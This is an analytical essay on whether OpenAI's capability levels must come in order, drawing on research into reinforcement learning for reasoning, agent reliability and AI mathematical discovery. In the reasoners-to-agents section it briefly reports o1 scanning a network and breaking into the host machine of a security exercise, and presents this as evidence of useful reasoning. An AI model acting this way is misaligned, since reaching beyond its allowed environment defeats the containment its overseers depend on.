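Even the 6% overstates what a weak model can learn. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest that developers often use to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time. Rewarding a lucky guess strengthens a chain of thought that had nothing to do with the answer.

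More attempts help up to a point. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often use far more attempts per question with this method than with older ones, because it scores each attempt only relative to the others. But no practical number of attempts will help a model that almost never succeeds. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards are scarcest when a model has had no exposure to a field or style of reasoning.

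This dependency is stronger than most in the ladder. Reward can improve a model only if the model already succeeds sometimes. The ladder's order would follow if conversation produced those early successes.

### What has to come first

DeepSeek tested almost exactly this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the group-relative method and applied it to a model already trained to follow instructions, which was the usual order. To make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek later applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with no conversational tuning.

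R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this during this stage. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time will solve it at least once in 16 attempts about 93% of the time, so pretraining alone had made the model more than accurate enough for reinforcement learning to work.

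DeepSeek also made an ordinary chat model, V3, from the same base, which allows a direct comparison. The table also includes R1, the finished model that DeepSeek released for general use. IF-Eval measures how often a model follows explicit instructions, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers its replies to those of a reference model.

| Test | V3 (chat model) | R1-Zero (no conversational tuning) | R1 (finished model) |
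|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, quality of replies | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero was much better than the chat model at reasoning and much worse at conversation. It was worse at following instructions than even the untuned base model, which scored 58.6%. Its output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. OpenAI's unpublished paper requires fluent language at level 1, so R1-Zero had a weak claim to that level, yet it outscored a good chatbot on the kind of problem that defines level 2. It did so without a calculator or a search engine, as Bloomberg's wording of level 2 requires.

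With these models, DeepSeek achieved good reasoning before good conversation, then used the reasoning model to help build the conversational one. R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of problems, and people and V3 rewrote them in a more natural style. DeepSeek trained a new copy of the base model on the results before further rounds of training. The first version followed instructions far better than R1-Zero (71.7% on IF-Eval) but did worse on AIME (59.0%), which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of rewritten examples. Its AIME performance recovered in later rounds.

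R1-Zero doesn't show that a model can reason without prior exposure to conversation. DeepSeek's prompt presented each problem as an exchange between a user and an assistant, and the base model's pretraining data, which came from the web, already contained both chatbot replies and chains of thought. It included many answers written by OpenAI's models and a great deal of mathematics and code with worked reasoning. The worked reasoning also qualifies McGrew's claim that people's reasoning is missing from the data, since there was enough of it for a model to imitate some of the time.

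R1-Zero does show that a model can learn to reason without a separate stage that turns it into a chatbot. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several much smaller models from other developers that also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and scored between 37% and 60% on AIME 2024. The quality of the pretrained model seems to matter a great deal. DeepSeek's attempt with a 32-billion-parameter model from another developer reached 47%, far below R1-Zero, whose base has 671 billion parameters. The two runs may have differed in other ways, so size may not explain the whole gap.

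This kind of reasoner therefore requires a pretrained language model that sometimes gets the answer right. Chatbots need a pretrained model too, so Levels 1 and 2 share a foundation. OpenAI sold a chatbot first partly because turning a pretrained model into a usable chatbot takes less work than turning it into a good reasoner. That supports the order as a forecast, and it fits OpenAI's early plan of unsupervised learning followed by reinforcement learning, but it doesn't make conversation a requirement for reasoning.

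### New abilities or better odds

If pretraining supplies the first successes, it may also supply the reasoning ability, and reinforcement learning may only make that ability more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving models many tries at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k shows how many of the problems a model can solve at all.

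Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average accuracy has risen from 5% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

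Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and problems involving images. They compared pretrained models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 families, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions further trained with reinforcement learning. Some tests allowed up to 1,024 attempts. The reinforcement-trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

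In a controlled run they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Stage of training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, accuracy nearly tripled, but the share of problems the model could solve at all fell. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that the base model did not.

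A model given hundreds of tries might guess the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the hardest problems that the base models had solved. They found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. Luck is even less of a concern in programming, because a guess is very unlikely to pass every test case. The team concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model's abilities limit what the trained model can solve.

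Other researchers disagree. Cai and colleagues divide the more optimistic studies into those that assess the reasoning as well as the answer, and those that find new abilities after longer, more carefully controlled training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites two papers whose titles state the optimistic view. Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that this training encourages correct reasoning even though it rewards only answers, and Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn new skills by combining old ones.

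The dispute is partly about whether combining existing skills counts as a new ability. If a model gets each step of a 30-step problem right 70% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 44,000 attempts, so 256 tries would almost never be enough. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the problem about 21% of the time. By the pass@256 measure, the model has gained a new ability, even though it could already do every step. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that the training runs they studied rarely produced gains of this kind, but they leave open whether much more training would.

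Cai and colleagues tried to train models to solve problems they previously could not. They gave each of five models 256 attempts per problem, then picked ten problems it could barely solve and ten that were slightly too hard for it. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these twenty, applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the procedure three times. Averaged over three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings.

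So the improvement needed a little outside help. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model can learn new reasoning patterns by imitating a stronger model. Both results fit the arithmetic of the all-failed group, since a model that never succeeds needs something other than reward to produce its first success.

The evidence comes mostly from short training runs and from models far smaller than the ones OpenAI sells, so it can't show what happens at the largest scale. If the sceptics are right, though, reaching level 2 mainly makes a model more reliable. That is still valuable to users, who usually have no verifier to pick the one correct answer out of 256. But the boundary between the levels would then depend on how many attempts a test allows, and a model may have much of a reasoner's ability before anyone trains it to reason.

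### Search without language

The dispute is about systems that begin with language. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without language, by playing against itself knowing only the rules. It became stronger than the best earlier programs at each game. To choose a move, it explored continuations, used a neural network to judge the resulting positions, and favoured the lines that looked best. During training, it adjusted the network using the results of its searches and games. If looking ahead and comparing alternatives counts as reasoning, AlphaZero reasoned extremely well without understanding language.

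It also avoided the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. In a game against itself, one side's loss is the other's win, so even random moves produce a winner to learn from, at least in Go, where draws are rare. The opponent improves at the same rate, which keeps the success rate near one half throughout training. A fixed mathematics problem doesn't adjust to the model's skill, so a beginner may fail every attempt. Yue and colleagues compare language models with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, and stress that a language model has vastly more possible outputs to explore. Go also has an astronomical number of possible games, but nearly every one ends with a result, whereas nearly every random string of words is nonsense and earns no reward.

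AlphaZero shows that skilled search does not require language. It is much weaker evidence against the ladder's order, because it could search only where programmers had supplied exact rules, a perfect simulator and a clear definition of winning, and it needed separate training for each game. A reasoner in OpenAI's sense has to take in problems from fields such as chemistry or law that nobody has translated into a game, which AlphaZero could not do. Pretraining on text gives a model a common format for such problems and much of the knowledge needed to solve them.

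## From reasoners to agents

Altman expected agents (level 3) to follow reasoners (level 2) quickly. At a T-Mobile event in September 2024, about a week after OpenAI released a preview of o1, he said the most exciting thing about level 2 was that it "enables level three relatively quickly", according to Axios. McKay's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path to Level Three AI* paraphrases the remark similarly. Two weeks later, in a DevDay clip included in the video *OpenAI*, Altman described making o1 "very agent-like" as "the one next step".

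"Enables" is a stronger word than the "best guess" Altman offered that November, because it implies that reasoning helps a system to act. He didn't explain how, but one of OpenAI's own tests of o1 gives a hint. Axios describes a security exercise in which o1 had to break into a program that turned out not to be running. o1 scanned the network, found a way into the machine hosting the exercise, and got the information from there. A system that could only follow a fixed list of steps would have stopped when it couldn't reach the program.

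The narrator of the DevDay video was more cautious. He wouldn't trust an o1 agent with his credit card unless it was 99.99% accurate, and he thought agents would need to correct their own mistakes. The main argument for putting reasoners before agents has the same two parts, reliability and self-correction.

### How small errors add up

Most jobs for an agent take many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the job, the agent completes a job of n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the length of job that it completes a share s of the time, set pⁿ equal to s and solve for n:

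n = ln s ÷ ln p

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula, and the table gives some of its results.

| Per-step reliability | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

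When p is close to 1, n is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of job an agent can do. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change the score on a test of single questions, but it would let the agent do jobs ten times longer. A modest gain in reasoning could therefore turn a system that answers questions well into one that can work alone for some time.

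Repairing errors has the same effect as avoiding them. If an agent catches and fixes a fraction c of its errors, its effective error rate is

(1 − p) × (1 − c).

An agent with 99% per-step reliability that repairs nine errors in ten has an effective error rate of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. It can complete 693 steps half the time, the same as an agent that is 99.9% reliable and repairs nothing. A chain of thought could plausibly improve both reliability and repair, since a model can work through a step before taking it and notice afterwards that the result looks wrong. OpenAI hasn't published this argument, but it would explain why Altman expected reasoning to bring agents quickly.

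It would also explain why the two wordings of level 3 differ so much in practice. Suppose booking a restaurant table takes 20 steps and several days of work takes 1,000. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its mistakes would book the table in 82% of attempts and finish the longer job in about one of every 23,000.

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, but real jobs often have one difficult step among many easy ones. If an agent is 99.9% reliable on each of 99 steps and 50% reliable on the last, it finishes the job about 45% of the time, and making the easy steps perfect would raise that to only 50%.

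It also assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake at step 10 doesn't make one at step 11 more likely. The calculation for repairs also assumes that every mistake can be undone, which isn't true of a payment or a sent email. If one error in five is irreversible, an agent with 99% per-step reliability that fixes all its other errors still has a 0.2% chance of failing at each step, so its chance of completing a task falls to 50% at about 346 steps.

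### Long tasks with and without thinking

Sinha and colleagues tested how language models perform on long tasks that require neither planning nor outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers chose the words, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

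They began with seven models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and told them to answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. That means its average reliability was at most about 95.5% per turn, so the models must have got worse in later turns.

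The decline came partly from the growing length of the text and partly from the models' own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has begun, so a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

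Self-conditioning violates the assumption that errors are independent. It affected larger models too, but not thinking models. When the researchers repeated the test on Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because the models did not refer to their earlier answers in their chains of thought. The researchers also suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model toward correct results instead of likely continuations.

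Another test measured how many words each model could add up in a single turn while still getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, no model, including DeepSeek-V3, managed more than six words. R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, managed more than 100. Among the other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, six words would require a per-step reliability of about 96%, 100 words 99.8% and 2,176 words 99.99%.

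This is good evidence that thinking makes long execution more reliable, but weak evidence about doctoral-level problem solving. The models used their chains of thought to add small numbers one after another, and what Altman called human-level reasoning involves much more than that. The sequence of steps does seem to matter, because sampling many quick answers and taking the most common one helped only slightly, even when it used as much text as a chain of thought.

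Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where an agent has many possible actions and often several good plans. They also examined other researchers' annotated records of failed agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They note that judging which steps in these records are correct is subjective.

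*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents built on reasoning models were generally more reliable than agents built on other models, although their reliability had improved less than their accuracy. Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of new models. A model can therefore become much better at solving problems, which is what level 2 measures, without becoming a much more reliable agent.

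### Catching and repairing mistakes

The other half of the argument, that reasoning lets agents repair their errors, has weaker support. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models that check their own reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. The survey also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-checking is especially bad at finding. If so, c may fall as p rises, and the two gains would partly cancel out.

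Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck their running total at every turn. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checking added so much text that they reached their context limit sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and some made arithmetic errors while checking.

Outside information can help a model recover from an error. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, a ledger of 400 entries to process one at a time. The model had to number each entry, add two figures, copy a code and report any code it had already seen. In one test, Serval secretly added 10 to the model's count partway through. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never recovered. When a reminder of the correct count preceded each later message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

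So the same model repaired nothing in one condition and everything in the other. The reminder came from software that had access to the right answer, and an agent doesn't usually have such help. But it gets other feedback from its surroundings, such as an error message when a program won't run. Some of an agent's ability to repair mistakes may therefore come from acting and seeing what happens.

Serval's results also contradict the assumption of equal steps, because no single value of p describes both counting and recognizing repeated codes. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 ordinary steps. Its error rate in recognizing repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second, partly because codes from hundreds of entries earlier could reappear only late in the task.

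Another possible remedy is to delete mistakes from the record. Sinha and colleagues found that models kept going for longer when they could see only the most recent turns. But the errors in that experiment existed only in the text, whereas an agent's errors can also change files, accounts or orders. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates errors in the text from their effects outside it, and finds that deleting the record hurts when those effects remain. For example, an agent that has deleted the wrong file needs to know that it did so to understand why the next program fails.

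### Whether the failure rate stays constant

These experiments use artificial tasks. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, uses more realistic ones, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. The compounding formula then applies to minutes instead of steps, which gives each agent a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

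Ord checked this idea against METR's results. If it is right, the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. METR had measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 15 minutes for 80% and 59 minutes for 50%. Ord considered the resulting ratio of 0.25 close enough, given the noise in the data. He also drew constant-rate curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fit roughly as well as METR's own curves, which have an extra adjustable parameter. He recommended a formal statistical test but didn't carry one out.

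One would expect a constant rate if a task consists of many subtasks and failing any of them ends the attempt. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. The people METR had tested seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, for which a constant rate predicts 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that is the prediction for six hours, so the gap is wider than he thought.) People may be better at correcting themselves, but Ord also noted that the human results combined people of different abilities, which would produce the same pattern.

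In February 2026 he gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A newer analysis had fitted METR's data with a curve in which an agent completes a task of length t with probability

exp(−(t ÷ λ)ᵏ).

Here λ sets the time scale, and k describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. As models improved over the years, their failure rates fell at every stage of a task, but k hardly changed. Reasoning models arrived during those years, so if k reflects an ability to recover, they did not obviously improve that ability.

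The value of k matters most to anyone who needs a dependable agent. With a constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would complete tasks of up to about nine minutes 99% of the time. If k were 0.6, that limit would drop to about half a minute. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than this one and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, so Ord concluded that such figures are deeply uncertain.

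Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of this kind cannot show that the failure rate falls. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard half of its tasks and eight hours on the easy half. Its average success rate would be 58% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. A constant failure rate that gives 58% at one hour would give 34% at two hours and 12% at four. The agent's failure rate is constant within every task, but it appears to fall because the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks by four hours. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

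Zhao's solution is to run an agent on the same task more than once. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, two one-hour successes are less likely than one two-hour success, because the agent has to get twice through the early period when failure is most likely. If the rate rises, the two one-hour successes are more likely.

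Zhao found no model in METR's data whose repeated runs gave clear evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the runs suggested that it rises. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained its human completion times. These findings rely on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, for instance that repeated runs are independent and that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. A rising rate might mean that mistakes accumulate, or that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. Agents clearly fail more often at long tasks than at short ones, but METR's results don't show whether they recover from mistakes along the way.

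### Acting without advanced reasoning

Even if reasoning makes agents more reliable, it may not be a prerequisite for building them. One way to test this is to look for a system that completes very long tasks with a model that isn't a reasoner.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built one for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. Leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

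The new system, MAKER, calls a language model separately for each move and shows it only what it needs for that move. It keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and it discards badly formatted answers because they often indicate confusion. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the vote chooses correctly with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ).

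At a per-step reliability of 99%, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in 970,000 steps, which gives a 34% chance of finishing all the moves without an error. A lead of four votes raises that chance to about 99%. MAKER completed the whole puzzle without a mistake, and Meyerson and colleagues report that fairly small non-reasoning models are good enough for the task.

Voting helped little for the models that Sinha and colleagues tested, probably because every vote came from a model with the same error-filled record in its context. MAKER, by contrast, starts each call with a fresh context.

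MAKER shows that the surrounding software can supply reliability that the model lacks, as Manheim had suggested. It also shows that long execution does not require advanced reasoning. But people had already decided what counted as a step, and the puzzle has exact rules. Few office jobs can be divided into steps so neatly, and an agent that had to work out the steps for itself might well need a reasoner.

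Much routine work, such as copying figures from invoices into a spreadsheet, comes with a plan. Manheim's point that people act competently without a doctorate applies best to such work. OpenAI's early game-playing agents acted without even using language, but only in narrow game environments.

Definitions of an agent can also make the order seem more certain than it is. Schneider (2025), in *Generative to Agentic AI*, defines agentic AI as a system capable of complex reasoning, including planning and reflection. This definition rules out an agent that cannot reason, but it doesn't show that such a system couldn't be built. Schneider also quotes OpenAI's definition of agentic systems as ones that "can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision". That definition doesn't mention reasoning, so it leaves open whether an agent needs it.

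Reasoning can depend on action, too. *ReAct* appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT and almost two years before o1. It describes how to prompt a language model to alternate between thoughts and actions. An ordinary agent chooses from a set of actions A. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is everything the model can express in language. Writing a thought doesn't change the outside world, but the thought stays in the text the model continues from.

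Suppose someone asks such a system which of two bridges is older. It writes that it needs both opening dates, searches for one, reads the result, writes that it still needs the other, and searches again. The system uses reasoning to decide what to look up, and the search supplies facts that reasoning alone could not produce. *ReAct* reports that combining reasoning and acting did better than either alone on a range of benchmarks.

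A later paper, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), found that *ReAct*'s gains came from worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test tasks, rather than from alternating thought and action. Small changes to those examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could affect the results. This weakens *ReAct* as evidence that early language models reasoned their way through tasks, but an agent still sometimes has to act to find out what it needs to know.

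*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices in the middle of long projects and found that they did worst on those whose results appear late. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest barely changed accuracy, by −0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models already reasoned longest about the hardest choices, which suggests that the information needed to decide wasn't available until later in the work. To get it, an agent would have to try an option and see what happened.

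OpenAI released its products in the order of the ladder. ChatGPT was on sale throughout 2023, the o1 preview came out in September 2024, and Operator and Deep Research were available by March 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI combined the reasoner and agent levels in o3, which it trained to use tools within its chain of thought. McGrew says in the Sequoia Capital interview that OpenAI had wanted this while it was training o1, whose preview version couldn't use tools, but that it was difficult to implement and took another six months.

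That fits Altman's "relatively quickly", but in McGrew's account, Operator depended on something other than reasoning. He recalls that in 2020, before they had seriously developed the idea of reasoning, OpenAI's researchers were already aiming for a model that could use a computer. He says they had to wait years for models to become good enough at handling images as well as text. The ladder has no level for this ability, although an agent needs it to see the buttons it clicks on a screen.

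## From agents to innovators

Whether an innovator (level 4) must first be an agent (level 3) depends on which description of an innovator OpenAI means. In its July 2024 document, OpenAI requires only that the AI can "aid in invention", and a system can do that by answering a chemist's questions, without taking any action. On this weak reading, a knowledgeable chatbot, or at most a reasoner, could reach level 4, so there is no reason to place level 4 after agents.

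Altman's description in the Y Combinator interview sets a much higher standard. A scientist who explores a poorly understood phenomenon over a long period has to try things, look at the results and choose what to try next. An agent in Bloomberg's demanding sense does the same for several days, usually with a known goal, whereas the scientist may need months and can't know beforehand what the answer will look like. On this strong reading, the definition of an innovator includes agency.

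Bloomberg's wording, a system that comes up with innovations itself, falls between the two. A model that wrote out a new proof in one long chain of thought would fit that description without having acted on anything.

### Altman's change of mind

Altman told Y Combinator that he had expected for some time that the step from level 3 to level 4 would be much harder than the step from level 2 to level 3, and would require some new ideas that were medium-sized or larger.

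A project from a hackathon (a short programming contest) weakened that belief. Y Combinator had held the contest for people building with o1. Its chief executive, Garry Tan, who was interviewing Altman, recalled that third place went to Camfer, a start-up that makes computer-aided design software. Camfer's entry repeatedly revised an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, turning a shape that wouldn't have flown into one with competitive lift. Tan thought this sounded like level 4. Altman answered that this and a few other demonstrations had convinced him that people could get a huge amount of innovation out of existing models by using them creatively.

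The airfoil is better evidence for the weak reading than for the strong one. People chose the problem, supplied the design software and decided that more lift was better. The model had to propose changes towards a goal that a computer can measure. In his explanation, Altman also credits the people who use the models creatively. Neither man compared the result with those of ordinary optimization programs, which engineers have used on wings for decades. Both had a stake in the example, since Y Combinator had funded Camfer and OpenAI had made the model.

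Altman put dates on the sequence in a talk at an investors' event, which Sequoia Capital published as *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025). He expected agents to do real work in 2025, mainly in coding, AI to discover new things in 2026, and robots to become economically important in 2027. He called this a guess off the top of his head.

The order matches levels 3 and 4 of the ladder, but his forecast for 2026 covers both readings of level 4, since he said AI might make very large scientific discoveries or help people make them. He also placed discovery a year before useful robots. If he is right about that, the first innovators will either be limited to fields that need no physical work or rely on people to do it.

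### Where research needs an agent

In a research project, somebody chooses a question, proposes an answer, tests it, interprets the result and decides what to do next. The cycle then starts again, sometimes with a different question. The table shows roughly what each part requires.

| Part of research | Does it need action? | How long does it take? | Can a verifier judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Only reading and looking around | Often years of familiarity with a field | No |
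| Proposing an answer | No | A moment or many months | Only through the test that follows |
| Testing the answer | Yes, unless a proof or a calculation settles it | Seconds to years | Often, if someone has defined success exactly |
| Interpreting the result | No | Usually not long | Rarely |
| Deciding what to do next | No | Not long, but it recurs throughout the project | No |

A researcher is studying a battery that loses its capacity too soon. She suspects that a film is forming on one electrode and that an additive would prevent it. To test this, she has to build some cells with the additive and some without, then charge and discharge them for weeks. The cells with the additive last longer, but she also assembled them on a different day. She has to judge whether that matters, and then whether to repeat the experiment, try another additive or give up on the film hypothesis. No program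 can determine which of these is the best use of the next month.

A machine in her place would need to act during the test and keep track of its purpose over many rounds, and its errors could compound as they do in any long task. A technician could do the handling, but the machine would still choose which cells to build and respond to the measurements for weeks, which is most of what makes a system an agent. On the strong reading, laboratory research therefore requires level 3 but not robots.

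A reader can check a mathematical proof without running an experiment, because its steps follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. In principle, a level 2 reasoner could find and check a proof within a single chain of thought, producing an invention without the agent capabilities of level 3.

### Open problems with a checker

Mathematicians can also have a computer check the proof. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step is valid. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results by its model Astra, each with a Lean proof. As SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out, a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. Lean automates the testing, but people still choose the question and interpret the result.

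Announcements of this kind seldom include failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate from them. To measure one, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models the same 68 open conjectures, all posed or popularized by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the 68 he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 that were still open. He required that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

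Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without internet access. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At $300 per attempt, Astra's rate works out to roughly $10,000 per solution.

Astra solved three more in further, less systematic attempts with larger budgets. The table counts all its attempts, including those in the main test.

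| Problem | Solved in | Cost of a solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 | 41 hours |

The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computation, including 172 failed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

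One example, Problem 1, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. In the set {3, 5, 6, 7}, the 16 possible selections, including the empty one, have 16 different sums. A set of n numbers has 2ⁿ selections, and if the largest number is N, no sum can exceed n × N, so N must be at least about 2ⁿ ÷ n. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that N can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, which would be a higher limit. The best earlier construction had an N of about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, no matter how small, there is a set whose N is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

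This clearly meets Bloomberg's wording of level 4, since people had failed to settle the question for 95 years. It will take longer to establish whether the disproof contains a significant new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often rearrange known techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small adjustment everyone had missed. Bloom has begun interpreting the disproof by restating it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

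Astra's solutions don't show that a system can invent without being an agent, because Astra worked as one. The software around it ran the model in a loop with a command line, a text editor and a to-do list, and let it delegate work to copies of itself. One of the disproofs of Problem 1 took three and a half days, which is long enough to fit Bloomberg's description of an agent. But Astra acted only on files inside a sealed container, and it received an exact verdict whenever it asked for one. In reported tests on another set of open conjectures, the more elaborate parts of this setup made no difference compared with a basic ReAct agent. A better test of whether a system must be an agent to invent would give the same model the same budget but no tools, which none of the reported runs did.

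In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture with a proof that was 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. When others later translated the proof into Lean, they needed 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that the prose could cite but that nobody had yet written in Lean. Writing such a proof may need only a reasoner, but getting it past a mechanical checker is a huge software engineering project, which is work for an agent. Some of the agency in these benchmark results may therefore be needed for the formal check rather than for the mathematics.

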